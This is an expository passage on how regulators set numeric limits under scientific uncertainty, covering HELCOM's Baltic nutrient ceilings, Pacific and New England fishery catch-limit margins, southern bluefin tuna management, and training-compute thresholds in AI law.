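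HELCOM then had to decide how clear the water should be. It accepted a Secchi depth up to 25 per cent below a reference level meant to describe the sea before eutrophication. In the Baltic Proper, the large central basin, the reference was 9.3 metres, so the target was about 7.0 metres. The measured depth was 6.3 metres. For chlorophyll, the green pigment used to gauge the amount of algae in the water, HELCOM accepted up to 50 per cent more than the reference level and called this a pragmatic approach. Both percentages are value judgements, like the accepted loss of fish in the lake.

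Modellers then calculated how much nitrogen and phosphorus each basin could receive. They ran a computer model of the sea with smaller and smaller inputs until the water became clear enough, first in the Baltic Proper, then in the Gulfs of Finland and Riga, and finally in the Danish Straits and the Kattegat, where the Baltic meets the North Sea. The two northern basins needed no cuts because fewer nutrients would flow north from a cleaner Baltic Proper. Each basin's ceiling, in tonnes per year, is called its *maximum allowable input*. HELCOM divided the required cuts among the countries mainly in proportion to what each contributed, after allowing for improvements in sewage treatment.

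Ministers accepted the figures as provisional. The plan called for periodic review of its targets "using a harmonised approach and most updated information", as HELCOM put it. In 2010 the ministers ordered a review, and in 2013 they adopted new ceilings.

### Similar totals with different contents

The table shows the totals for the whole sea in tonnes per year. All three versions compare the ceilings with average inputs in 1997–2003. The cuts for 2021 are the difference between those average inputs and the ceilings, because by then HELCOM had stopped expressing national commitments as cuts.

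| | 2007 | 2013 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that count | Water only | Water and air | Water and air |
| Nitrogen input, 1997–2003 | 736,714 | 910,343 | 980,940 |
| Nitrogen ceiling | 601,713 | 792,209 | 792,209 |
| Nitrogen cut | 135,000 | 118,134 | 188,731 |
| Phosphorus input, 1997–2003 | 36,310 | 36,893 | 37,546 |
| Phosphorus ceiling | 21,060 | 21,716 | 21,716 |
| Phosphorus cut | 15,250 | 15,177 | 15,830 |

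The 2013 review lowered the phosphorus ceiling by some 5,600 tonnes a year, if phosphorus from the air is counted in both the old and new ceilings. The phosphorus rows show almost no change because the 2007 ceiling left out airborne phosphorus, which HELCOM then put at 6,300 tonnes a year. Including it brings the old ceiling to about 27,400 tonnes. About 4,200 tonnes of the reduction come from better data, because a survey of measurements cut the estimate for airborne phosphorus to 2,100 tonnes. The other 1,400 or so come from the new model, the new indicators and, in basins that needed no cuts, new data on rivers.

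The recalculation also shifted the required cuts between basins. The phosphorus cut for the Gulf of Finland nearly doubled, from 2,000 to 3,909 tonnes, while the Gulf of Riga's fell from 750 to 308. In the Danish Straits, the required nitrogen cut fell from 15,000 tonnes to zero.

According to HELCOM's *Summary report on the development of revised Maximum Allowable Inputs (MAI)* (2013), modellers used only water clarity to calculate the 2007 ceilings, then added chlorophyll, winter concentrations of dissolved nitrogen and phosphorus, and oxygen in 2013. If each ceiling has to satisfy every indicator, adding an indicator can only lower it or leave it unchanged. But HELCOM also tightened some target values and relaxed others. The required summer clarity rose from 7.0 to 7.4 metres in the Baltic Proper and fell from 6.0 to 5.5 metres in the Gulf of Finland.

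The 2007 model calculated yearly averages, although HELCOM had set its clarity targets for summer. Its successor, BALTSEM, simulates currents, layers of water, groups of plankton and the exchange of nutrients with the sea floor. The modellers ran it for 125 simulated years so that the sea could adjust to a given set of inputs, then averaged the indicators over the next 75. They used many such runs to work out how each indicator responds to nitrogen and phosphorus, and then looked for the largest inputs that would still meet the targets.

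They made exceptions in two basins. In the Bothnian Bay, the northernmost basin, they dropped the phosphorus indicator because the model reproduced it badly. They also waived the nitrogen target there and in the Gulf of Riga, because algae in both run short of phosphorus long before nitrogen. These choices are sensible, but they made the set of indicators depend partly on the model's weaknesses. HELCOM was still investigating possible model bias in the Danish Straits, the basin where the 15,000-tonne cut had just disappeared, and described it as an especially complex case.

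HELCOM did not estimate how much of the change in the ceilings came from the new model and how much from the new targets. Modellers could find out by running the old model with the new targets and the new model with the old ones. Without such runs, a government whose required cut has doubled can't tell whether the increase came from better knowledge of the sea or from stricter targets.

### A country's share depends on its past

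All the changes in the 2021 column come from revised data. Gustafsson and Svendsen (2021), in *Revised Nutrient Input Ceilings to the BSAP update*, recalculated the national ceilings but kept the ceiling for each basin unchanged. Other modellers had meanwhile raised their estimate of the nitrogen that fell on the sea in 1997–2003 from 227,000 to 294,000 tonnes a year, which is the main reason the nitrogen cut in the table grows by 70,000 tonnes.

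In some basins, keeping the ceiling while changing the data makes little sense. Where the model had shown no need for a cut in 2013, HELCOM set the ceiling at the estimated input of 1997–2003, which for nitrogen in the Bothnian Bay was 57,622 tonnes. By 2021 the estimate for those same years had risen to 62,984 tonnes, so on paper the bay needed a cut of 9 per cent, although no new finding about its algae supported one. If the old input was harmless, the ceiling should have gone up with the estimate. The discrepancy has done little harm in practice, because nitrogen inputs to the bay have since fallen below the ceiling.

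Data on the past also decide how countries share a basin's ceiling. The rule is

country's ceiling = (M − O) × country's past input ÷ all countries' past inputs

where M is the basin's maximum allowable input and O is the part set aside for sources outside the scheme, such as shipping. Suppose M is 90 tonnes, O is zero, and in the reference years country A put in 80 tonnes and country B 40. Their ceilings are 60 and 30. Now A corrects its records and finds that it had really put in 140 tonnes. Its ceiling rises to 70 and B's drops to 20, although B has done nothing.

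Something like this happened in the Gulf of Riga, where Latvia corrected its figures for past phosphorus inputs and reported much higher ones. New estimates also attributed to Latvia more of the phosphorus that rivers carry across its borders. Its ceiling for the gulf rose by 96 per cent, while Estonia's fell by 23 per cent. The rule gives a country a higher ceiling if it finds that it used to pollute more, though nothing suggests that Latvia corrected its data for this reason.

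The ceilings have one clear advantage over the earlier commitments to cut by so many tonnes. In the example, A and B originally had to cut 30 tonnes between them, from 120 to 90. If they had really been putting in 180 tonnes, a cut of 30 would leave 150, far too much for the sea. Ceilings still add up to 90 whatever the records show. The drawback, according to Gustafsson and Svendsen, is that countries want a commitment that shows clearly how much effort they have promised, and the effort needed to meet a ceiling changes when the data change.

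### Whether cutting nitrogen helps

All three versions assume that the countries should cut both nutrients, which greatly affects the cost. Sewage works can remove much of the phosphorus, but to reduce nitrogen substantially, countries also have to change farming on thousands of fields. Some ecologists think that much of this effort is wasted, because certain cyanobacteria can take nitrogen from the air (*nitrogen fixation*) and may replace the nitrogen that farmers keep out of the sea.

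The best-known evidence comes from Lake 227, a small lake in Ontario that the Canadian ecologist David Schindler and his colleagues began to fertilize in 1969. They kept the phosphorus constant, reduced the nitrogen from 1975 and stopped adding it in 1990. Nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria took over, and in 2008 the team reported that the lake was still highly eutrophic. Schindler concluded that authorities should control phosphorus, and that cutting nitrogen alone could even favour the cyanobacteria. A 37-year experiment on a whole lake is unusually strong evidence, but its interpretation is disputed. In 2010 Thad Scott and Mark McCarthy reanalysed the records and argued that the lake had slowly lost nitrogen after 1990 and that its algae had declined. They inferred that fixation had not fully replaced the nitrogen the researchers had stopped adding.

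Daniel Conley, Donald Boesch and colleagues argued in 2009 for controlling both nitrogen and phosphorus, especially where rivers reach the sea. Nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria do well in lakes and in the brackish Baltic Proper, but they rarely bloom in water as salty as the Kattegat's, so algae there can remain short of nitrogen. Even in the Baltic Proper, the large spring bloom usually ends when the nitrogen runs out, months before the cyanobacteria bloom. Conley and colleagues also pointed to the Neuse River in North Carolina. When authorities reduced phosphorus there, algae in the fresh water declined and used less nitrogen, leaving more to flow downstream and feed blooms in the estuary.

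Evidence from the Swedish coast supports both sides. The water near Stockholm became clearer after sewage works began removing phosphorus in the early 1970s. In Himmerfjärden, a bay farther south, algae declined when the local works removed most of its nitrogen, and the cyanobacteria did not make up the loss. In 2005 the Swedish environmental agency convened an expert panel that included Boesch and Schindler. The panel agreed on cutting phosphorus but split over cutting nitrogen in the Baltic Proper.

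HELCOM's 2007 scenarios suggest that phosphorus is the nutrient to cut in the inner basins. In one, better sewage treatment and phosphorus-free detergents reduced phosphorus inputs by 41 per cent and nitrogen inputs by only 5. Algal growth fell by half in the Gulfs of Finland and Riga and by a quarter in the Baltic Proper, and the area of sea floor short of oxygen shrank by 30 per cent. The Kattegat hardly benefited. In another scenario, the best possible farming practices removed 116,000 tonnes of nitrogen and 5,600 of phosphorus, with little effect on cyanobacteria. But the scenarios can't settle the dispute over how readily cyanobacteria replace missing nitrogen, because modellers have to build in an assumption about it.

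Phosphorus cuts are strongly supported everywhere in the Baltic except perhaps in its saltiest part. Nitrogen cuts are well supported in the Kattegat and in many coastal waters, but much less so in the open Baltic Proper, where most of the nitrogen cuts in HELCOM's plan fall. HELCOM describes the link between nitrogen inputs and nitrogen concentrations there as rather weak, partly because of nitrogen fixation, and regards the nitrogen target as the greatest source of uncertainty in most ceilings.

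### Phosphorus from the sea floor

The phosphorus that rivers deliver this year is only part of what feeds the algae. Over decades, dead algae have carried phosphorus to the bottom, where much of it binds to iron in the sediment as long as there is oxygen. When the oxygen runs out, the iron dissolves and releases the phosphorus, some of which returns to the surface and feeds cyanobacteria. The cyanobacteria add nitrogen to the water. More dead algae then sink and use up more oxygen.

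The Baltic is particularly prone to this because salty, heavy water from the North Sea lies beneath fresher water from the rivers. The two layers mix poorly, so the deep water gets most of its oxygen from occasional inflows through the Danish Straits. In 2002 Conley and colleagues found that yearly changes in dissolved phosphorus in the Baltic Proper followed the area of oxygen-poor bottom rather than the supply from land. Phosphorus in the water can therefore rise the summer after a country halves its discharges.

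Phosphorus leaves the sea only when sediment buries it permanently or currents carry it out. HELCOM's model runs suggest that the indicators may take half a century or more to reach their targets after inputs fall to the ceilings, though significant improvements should appear after one or two decades. In the 2013 runs, nitrogen fixation in the Gulf of Finland fell by almost 20 per cent in the first year. HELCOM considers the timing less certain than the final state, because nobody knows exactly how the stored phosphorus will behave when oxygen returns.

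### Inputs fell and the sea hardly changed

After adjusting for wet and dry years, phosphorus inputs in 2023 were 33 per cent lower than in 1997–2003 and nitrogen inputs 11 per cent lower, according to HELCOM's *Inputs of nutrients (nitrogen and phosphorus) to the sub-basins 1995-2023* (2026). Based on the 2021 estimates of past inputs, the ceilings require cuts of 42 per cent for phosphorus and 19 per cent for nitrogen. Three years earlier, HELCOM (2023) had put the reductions achieved at 28 and 12 per cent, so phosphorus inputs are still falling while nitrogen inputs have stalled.

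Four of the seven basins now meet their ceilings for both nitrogen and phosphorus, but the Baltic Proper meets neither. In 2023 it received about 381,000 tonnes of nitrogen and 9,100 tonnes of phosphorus, before any correction for the weather. Its ceilings are 325,000 and 7,360 tonnes.

The nitrogen figure is also weak evidence of how well the Baltic plan itself works. For the sea as a whole, HELCOM finds a significant decline only in nitrogen from the air, which other treaties and European laws also regulate. Waterborne nitrogen rose by 9 per cent in the Baltic Proper and by 20 per cent in the Gulf of Riga. If the plan deserves credit, it is probably for reducing phosphorus, but judging that would require knowing how many sewage works the countries would have built without it.

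The sea has changed much less than the inputs. HELCOM's assessment for 2016–2021 found eutrophication in more than nine tenths of the Baltic's area, about as much as in the assessment for 2011–2016. Swedish surveys in recent years have found almost no oxygen at the bottom in about a fifth of the Baltic Proper and the adjoining gulfs. The plan missed its first deadline, since the sea was still eutrophic in 2021, but according to HELCOM's own model that date was never realistic for the open sea. The fifty-year recovery period has not yet begun in the Baltic Proper, where inputs are still above the ceilings.

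### A slow sea or a wrong model

When a model forecasts improvement in fifty years, nearly any disappointing measurement before then can be explained away. Suppose a basin holds 100 units of phosphorus and the countries permanently cut inputs by 40 per cent. Modellers expect the stock to fall exponentially towards 60 with a time constant of 25 years, so after t years it should be 100 − 40 × (1 − e^(−t/25)). The table compares this forecast with two cases in which it is wrong. In the first, the stock still settles at 60, but with a time constant of 75 years. In the second, the stock never falls below 90, perhaps because the sediment keeps releasing phosphorus.

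| Years after the cut | Model is right | Sea is slower than the model | Stock never falls below 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87 | 95 | 97 |
| 20 | 78 | 91 | 94 |
| 50 | 65 | 81 | 91 |

If weather and saltwater inflows move the stock up or down by 5 units from year to year, and the model predicts 78 after twenty years, samples showing 90 or more would give an evaluator good reason to doubt the model. It would still be very hard to tell from the stock alone whether the sea was responding slowly or the countries' cuts were too small ever to be enough. The difference would be clear by year 50, after most of the ministers had died.

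To find out sooner, evaluators have to test other predictions of the same model. They should first rerun it with the actual nutrient inputs and weather. The published forecasts cannot fairly be compared with today's sea, because they assume that inputs drop to the ceilings at once, which never happened. A run with the real inputs gives an expected value for each indicator in each year, with a range for natural variation. If measurements repeatedly fall outside that range on the same side, the sea's slow response cannot explain the mismatch, because the model already accounts for it.

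They can also check the places where the sea should respond quickly. HELCOM expects faster changes in coastal waters after a large discharge is removed, and probably in the eastern Gulf of Finland. Phosphorus inputs to that gulf have fallen by 48 per cent, more than anywhere else in the Baltic. If algae there did not decline, after allowing for phosphorus from the Baltic Proper, the link between nutrients and algae would be in doubt. The clearer water near Stockholm suggests that this link is sound and that the uncertainty lies mostly in the deep basins.

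For those basins, sediment measurements are the useful ones. If the sea is only responding slowly, the stock of phosphorus that the sediment can still release should be shrinking at about the predicted rate, even if conditions at the surface haven't changed. If the stock isn't shrinking, or if the sediment keeps releasing phosphorus after oxygen returns, the modellers have the chemistry wrong and the ceilings may be too high. Evaluators would also have to allow for warming, since warm water holds less oxygen. In 2013 HELCOM said it lacked the tools to calculate ceilings for a changing climate and proposed revising them at intervals instead.

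These tests mean little unless the modellers first publish their predictions, including the results that would make them give up the model. HELCOM has published long-run curves for the Baltic Proper and describes BALTSEM's timing as rather conservative compared with other models. If several models were run with the same real inputs, measurements over the next decade could show which should be used to set the next ceilings.

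## Fish catch limits: a safety margin computed from past errors

It may take decades to find out whether the Baltic models were right. Fisheries scientists learn of their mistakes sooner because they estimate the size of the same fish stocks every few years and can compare the results. On the US Pacific coast, they have used the differences among past estimates to calculate how far below the best estimate of a stock's sustainable catch the limit should be.

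### From a stock assessment to a catch limit

Assessment scientists cannot count the fish in the sea, so they estimate the size of a stock by fitting a computer model of growth, reproduction and death to catch records, survey hauls and the ages of sampled fish. They also estimate the rate of fishing that would give the largest catch the stock can sustain in the long run. If the stock is estimated at 100,000 tonnes and that rate is 10 per cent a year, the *overfishing limit* is 10,000 tonnes, and any catch above that counts as overfishing.

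In 2006 Congress amended the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fisheries law, to require the eight regional councils that manage fishing in federal waters to set yearly catch limits. Each council's scientific committee first recommends an *acceptable biological catch*, normally the overfishing limit minus an allowance for scientific uncertainty. The council's own limit cannot exceed this figure. The west coast council typically sets its limit equal to the acceptable biological catch (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2019).

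The Act does not specify how likely a council's catch limit must be to prevent overfishing. Judges set a minimum probability in a dispute over summer flounder, an Atlantic flatfish that was recovering from severe overfishing. For the 1999 quota, an advisory committee recommended 14.6 million pounds, which had a 50 per cent chance of keeping fishing within the target rate. The regional council wanted 20.2 million pounds, which had a 3 per cent chance. The National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal agency that makes the final decision, rejected that as too risky and chose 18.5 million pounds, which had an 18 per cent chance.

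An environmental group sued, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected the quota in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Daley* (2000). The Act required the Service to "prevent overfishing", and a regulation required it to "assure" that fishing stayed within the target rate. The judges reasoned that a quota at least four times as likely to fail as to succeed could do neither, and that the chance of success had to be at least 50 per cent. A quota that only just met this minimum would still be as likely to fail as to succeed, and the court left the councils to decide how much safer to be.

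Federal guidelines later adopted the same figure. A council can base its policy on an accepted probability that the acceptable biological catch will not cause overfishing, and that probability must be at least 50 per cent (text reprinted in Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2017). Councils may use other methods, but the acceptable biological catch can never exceed the overfishing limit. *Fisheries of the United States; National Standard 1 Guidelines* explains that the guidelines are advisory and lack the force of law.

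### The Pacific formula

The Pacific council turns an accepted probability into tonnes of fish with this formula:

catch = overfishing limit × exp(σ × z)

P* ("P star") is the chance of overfishing that the council accepts. The number z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share P* of the area to its left. It is 0 for a P* of 0.50, −0.126 for 0.45 and −0.253 for 0.40. Sigma (σ) is the typical size of the assessment error on a logarithmic scale. This scale treats errors as multiples of the true value, so an estimate twice the true value is as likely as one half the true value.

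With σ at 0.36 and P* at 0.45, the formula gives exp(0.36 × −0.126) = 0.956. If the errors have this spread, there is a 45 per cent chance that the true overfishing limit is below 95.6 per cent of its estimate. The stock with an estimated limit of 10,000 tonnes would be allowed a catch of 9,560 tonnes. The table gives the catch as a percentage of the estimated limit.

| Assessment error | P* = 0.50 | P* = 0.45 | P* = 0.40 |
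|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.36 | 100 | 95.6 | 91.3 |
| σ = 0.5 | 100 | 93.9 | 88.1 |
| σ = 1.0 | 100 | 88.2 | 77.6 |
| σ = 2.0 | 100 | 77.8 | 60.2 |

Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011) describe the method, which the council's scientific committee developed, in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*. They call σ a purely technical matter and P* a policy decision. The Pacific council publishes these two inputs separately, so anyone can see which has changed, whereas in the lake example the value judgement and the causal estimate were combined in a single number.

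The size of the margin depends heavily on the policy input, P*. Lowering P* from 0.45 to 0.40 roughly doubles the margin, from 4.4 to 8.7 per cent, and at 0.50 there is no margin, however poor the science. The council chose 0.45 for stocks with plenty of data and, with some exceptions, 0.40 for the rest. These choices leave a 45 or 40 per cent chance of overfishing, which is higher than most people would expect from a safety margin.

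Part of the scientific input is also set by convention. The committee used twice the σ of the well-studied stocks for stocks with moderate data, and four times that σ for stocks with poor data. Its members agreed that uncertainty could not be smaller where data were scarcer, but they had no measurements to support the factors of two and four.

### How scientists estimated the error

Every stock assessment comes with a statistical error, but scientists calculate that error by assuming that the model is right. For 17 stocks on the Pacific coast, Ralston and colleagues found that this error averaged 18 per cent of the estimated biomass, the total weight of the fish. They suspected that the real uncertainty was larger, because new assessments kept changing the estimates for earlier years. Scientists had assessed Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied fish on the coast, 15 times, and their estimates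 of the weight of spawning whiting in 1985 ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes.

Ralston and colleagues therefore collected 81 assessments of the 17 stocks and measured how much their estimates differed for the same stock in the same year. Suppose three assessments estimate the size of a stock in 1995 at 80,000, 100,000 and 125,000 tonnes. On the logarithmic scale, these estimates lie 0.22 below the average, on it and 0.22 above it, so their standard deviation, σ for this stock and year, is 0.22. Pooling the deviations for all the stocks gave a σ of 0.358, which the committee rounded to 0.36. This is equivalent to an error of about 37 per cent, twice the average error reported in the assessments themselves.

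Shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, shows why reported precision can mislead. Its latest assessment had a statistical error of only 9 per cent, the joint lowest of the group, but its successive assessments disagreed more than those of any other stock, with a σ of 0.92. The estimated biomass changed because scientists revised their view of which sizes of fish the nets catch.

Ralston and colleagues described 0.36 as a lower bound because they had measured only disagreement about biomass and had treated the sustainable rate of fishing as known exactly. Successive assessments also reuse much of the same data, so they are far from independent.

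### Why the margin grew

Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019) addressed part of this problem in *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits*. They used each assessment of seven stocks to project the overfishing limit forward, since managers need next year's limit more than the biomass of twenty years ago. Disagreement among the projected limits gave a σ of 0.533, or 0.485 when the projections included random variation in the number of young fish. Updating the old method with newer assessments barely changed its σ, which became 0.389.

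The scientific committee asked for another version with one-year projections, which gave 0.439. Agreement happened to be better for the seven stocks than for the full set, so the committee scaled the result up to 0.439 × 0.389/0.342 = 0.50. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) recommended this value as the new baseline. It widens the margin from 4.4 to 6.1 per cent at a P* of 0.45.

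The committee also made σ grow by 7.5 per cent of its baseline for each year that an assessment ages, which the council's groundfish team nicknamed the "staleness penalty". After ten years σ reaches 0.84, and the margin is 10.0 per cent at a P* of 0.45 or 19.1 per cent at 0.40. A new assessment resets σ. The catch limit therefore becomes stricter automatically if nobody updates the science, a sensible feature that the acid rain and Baltic limits lack. It also gives fishing companies a reason to support new surveys.

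### Gulf of Maine cod

A much larger error came to light on the other side of the country, in the Gulf of Maine off New England. In 2008 scientists estimated that the gulf had held 33,877 tonnes of adult cod the year before. The previous assessment, in 2005, had given 18,800 tonnes. They also changed how they calculated the size of a fully rebuilt stock and lowered it from 82,830 to 58,248 tonnes, according to a table of past results in the *53rd SAW Assessment Report*, the official report on the next assessment.

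The two revisions together took the cod off the list of overfished stocks. A stock counts as overfished when it is below half its rebuilt size. That threshold was 29,124 tonnes under the new figure. Under the old one it would have been 41,415 tonnes, and the cod would have stayed on the list. Fishermen's Voice's *Dramatic Cod Decline Bodes Ill for Fishermen* reported that scientists expected full recovery by 2014 and that regulators set catch limits accordingly.

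In late 2011 a new assessment overturned all this. An official told the same monthly newspaper for the Maine fishing industry, in *Codfish Stock Report Sparks Fear*, that the cod stock in 2010 was at only about 20 per cent of its rebuilt size and that boats were fishing at nearly five times the overfishing level. *A. Gulf of Maine Cod Assessment Summary for 2011* put the rebuilt size at 61,218 tonnes, so the stock was down to roughly 12,000 tonnes.

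The two estimates are for different years, so some of the difference could be a real decline between 2007 and 2010. But the scientists also concluded that cod had already been much scarcer in 2008 than they had thought. Because the 2008 assessment had led people to expect growth, the gap between 12,000 and 33,877 tonnes, if anything, understates the error in the forecast for 2010.

This rough test assumes that the sustainable catch is proportional to the stock. On that assumption, a limit calculated from 33,877 tonnes would have had to fall by nearly two thirds to suit a stock of 12,000 tonnes. With a P* of 0.40, the Pacific formula would have cut the limit by 9 per cent using the old σ, or 12 per cent using the new one. Even with the penalty for a ten-year-old assessment, the cut would have been only 19 per cent. New England's council used a simpler margin, fishing at three quarters of the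 overfishing rate, which was also far too small. With σ at 0.36, the formula would have produced a two-thirds cut only if a council had set the acceptable chance of overfishing at 0.2 per cent.

An overestimate this large doesn't prove that σ is wrong, because with σ at 0.5 one should happen about once in 50 assessments, and American scientists have carried out hundreds. The more basic problem is that P* limits how often overfishing occurs, not how severe it is. A catch 1 per cent over the true limit and a catch three times the true limit both count as one case of overfishing, though only the second can ruin a stock.

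The new assessment led to a sharp cut in the catch allowed to fishermen, who had caught between about 5,000 and 11,000 tonnes of cod a year in the previous five years. The Service allowed 6,700 tonnes in 2012 to make the cut less abrupt. Fishermen's Voice's *Collapse of Cod Fishery Blamed on Inadequate Assessment* reported a warning from one of the Service's officials that this would mean a catch of about 2,000 tonnes in 2013. The limit for 2013 was 1,550 tonnes. Current guidelines let councils phase in a new limit over up to three years, but only if the catch stays below the overfishing limit throughout. This would have helped little here, because the old catches were several times too high.

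### Random errors and wrong models

Some assessment errors are random. A survey vessel may trawl through a dense shoal one spring and miss it the next, making one estimate too high and another too low. Comparing many estimates shows how large such errors are. But if every assessment relies on the same mistaken belief about the fish, the estimates may agree closely even though they are all off in the same direction.

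Suppose a stock weighs 50,000 tonnes and three assessments put it at 90,000, 100,000 and 110,000. Each estimate is the true weight multiplied by a shared error of 2 and by a small error of its own. The shared error cancels out when scientists compare the estimates with each other, so σ is 0.10 however large the shared error is. At a P* of 0.40, the formula would cut the catch by 2.5 per cent, when the right cut is 50 per cent.

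The natural death rate is hard to measure because scientists can count the fish that boats land but rarely see those that die from predators, disease or old age. Almost all the assessments that Ralston and colleagues reviewed used fixed values for key quantities of this kind. Scientists commonly assume a natural death rate of 0.2, at which 82 per cent of the fish survive each year if nobody catches them, and 37 per cent are left after five years. If the true rate has risen to 0.4, only 14 per cent are left after five years, so scientists who forecast the stock with the old rate expect nearly three times as many survivors as there will be. A second team that assumes the same rate will make the same mistake, so agreement between the two teams is not evidence that the rate is right.

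The Pacific method accounts for model errors that scientists have already corrected, as with the thornyhead, so its σ is twice the error reported in the assessments themselves. The method can't account for errors that nobody has noticed yet, or for changes in nature that make the past a poor guide. Ralston and colleagues say they left out the effects of climate because these would be hard to quantify.

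When scientists assessed the cod again in 2012, reviewers accepted two models, one with a constant natural death rate of 0.2 and one in which the rate had risen to 0.4, because the data did not show which was right. In 2015 Andrew Pershing and colleagues argued that the exceptionally fast warming of the Gulf of Maine had reduced the number of young cod and probably killed more of the older ones, so catch limits calculated without accounting for temperature had been too high. Other fisheries scientists disputed this. Nobody has established how much of the 2008 error came from a wrong model and how much from chance errors in the data.

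Considering a second model would not have helped in 2008. Another team had fitted a different kind of model, with survey data going back to 1964, and concluded that the cod were already above their rebuilt size. The 2011 assessment's estimate was lower than those of both models, so even a manager who allowed for the whole range between them would have missed it.

The fishermen also had reason to think cod were plentiful, because their catch per day stayed high while the stock shrank. As the cod declined, they gathered in a small area in the western gulf, and the boats followed them there. Catch rates are a common indicator of abundance, and all assessments that relied on them would have made the same error.

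### Testing the rule in several simulated seas

Fisheries scientists also use *management strategy evaluation*, which deals with rival causal models more directly. They look for a rule for setting catches that works acceptably whichever model is right, so they don't have to choose between the models. Scientists advising the International Whaling Commission developed the approach in the 1980s, after years of disputes over whale numbers.

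Scientists build several simulated seas, each with different assumptions about births, deaths or the quality of the data. In each one, a simulated survey produces imperfect measurements. The rule being tested calculates a catch limit from those measurements, without using the true number of fish. The computer removes the catch, lets the remaining fish breed, and repeats the process for the next year. After hundreds of runs, each covering several decades, the scientists compare how much fish each rule yielded and how often the stock collapsed under it.

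A small calculation shows why the choice of rule matters. It uses a stock that would weigh 100,000 tonnes without fishing. When the stock weighs B thousand tonnes, it grows by r × B × (1 − B/100) thousand tonnes a year. In the first case, r is 0.4, as the scientists expect. In the second, r is 0.2, perhaps because more fish die. In the third, r is 0.4, but the survey overestimates the stock by 50%. The table shows the weight at which the stock settles in each case, with the yearly catch in brackets, both in thousands of tonnes.

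| Rule | As expected | Slower growth | Survey too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 9,000 tonnes every year | 66 (9.0) | collapse | 66 (9.0) |
| Catch 15% of the measured stock | 63 (9.4) | 25 (3.8) | 44 (9.8) |
| Catch 10% of the measured stock | 75 (7.5) | 50 (5.0) | 63 (9.4) |

If the scientists were confident that the first sea was the right one, they would choose the 15 per cent rule, which gives the highest catch there. The 10 per cent rule catches a fifth less in that sea, but it keeps the stock at or above half its unfished size in all three. It also yields more than the 15 per cent rule if growth turns out to be slow. How much catch to give up for this protection is again a value judgement.

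The test covers only the conditions that the modellers thought to simulate. Suppose growth is slow and the fish crowd together as the cod did, so that the survey still measures 75,000 tonnes while the stock shrinks. The 10 per cent rule would then allow a catch of 7,500 tonnes a year from a stock that can replace at most 5,000, and the stock would eventually collapse.

### Southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin tuna is a long-lived fish that breeds between Java and Australia and sells for high prices as sushi. By about 2010, its breeding stock had fallen to around 5 per cent of its size before fishing began. An international commission sets the catch limits, and its members had disagreed for years about the state of the stock.

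The commission had already chosen a simulation-tested rule in 2005, but shelved it a year later when investigators found signs that boats had for many years caught far more tuna than they reported. The simulations had relied on catch records that were badly wrong, so the scientists had to rebuild the simulations with several assumptions about the unreported catch.

In 2011 the commission adopted a new rule, the Bali Procedure. It used the catch rates of Japanese longline boats and the number of young tuna seen from aircraft off southern Australia. Every three years a formula turned these into a catch limit, which could change by at most 3,000 tonnes at a time. The scientists had tested candidate rules in simulations that assumed different death rates, breeding success and links between catch rates and abundance. They then adjusted the rule to give a 70 per cent chance of rebuilding the breeding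 stock to 20 per cent of its original size by 2035.

The stock reached that level by the 2020 assessment, about 15 years early. The catch limit also rose, from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 17,647 in 2018 and 20,647 in 2024. Agreeing on the rule in advance probably made the early restraint easier to accept, because the members did not have to renegotiate the science each time.

The rule's contribution to the recovery is uncertain. The commission had cut the catch limit by about a fifth in 2009, before the rule existed, and had tightened its controls on unreported fishing. Several good years for young tuna also helped. Reaching the target so early suggests that the simulations were somewhat pessimistic. That pessimism was good for the tuna but probably reduced the fishing fleets' catch.

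The rule also depended on continued data collection, and it lost one of its two inputs when the aerial survey ended in 2017. In 2019 the commission replaced it with a rule that adds genetic methods to the catch rates. Scientists use tissue samples to identify young tuna when boats catch them again, and they estimate the number of adults from how often they find a parent and its offspring among the sampled fish.

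Each year the commission's scientists also check whether new data fall outside the range the simulations projected. If they do, the scientists can declare "exceptional circumstances" and advise the member governments to depart from the formula, which puts the decision back into negotiation.

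## Training compute: an AI threshold set on an input

When legislators began writing rules for the most capable AI models in 2023, they had almost no record of past harm from which to calculate a limit. They chose *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is many causal steps removed from any harm. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, which a computer changes little by little during training until the model predicts its training text well. Developers usually measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point.

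Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 10^25 operations, the line in European law, would keep a thousand chips busy for a year. (Chips in real training runs work well below their top speed, so a developer would need more of them.)

### Four sets of rules

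President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training, report how they protected the trained parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The Secretary of Commerce could change these numbers without asking Congress. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

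The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the European market. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months.

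California's 2025 law returned to the 10^26 threshold and counts later training as well as the first run. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on its model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. From 2027 a state department will recommend changes to these definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. New York amended its law, which takes effect in January 2027, to use similar tests. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* names Illinois as the latest state to advance such legislation and describes the three states as moving towards a common baseline. By June 2026 Congress was also considering a national law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published its own blueprint that month alongside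 a bipartisan draft.

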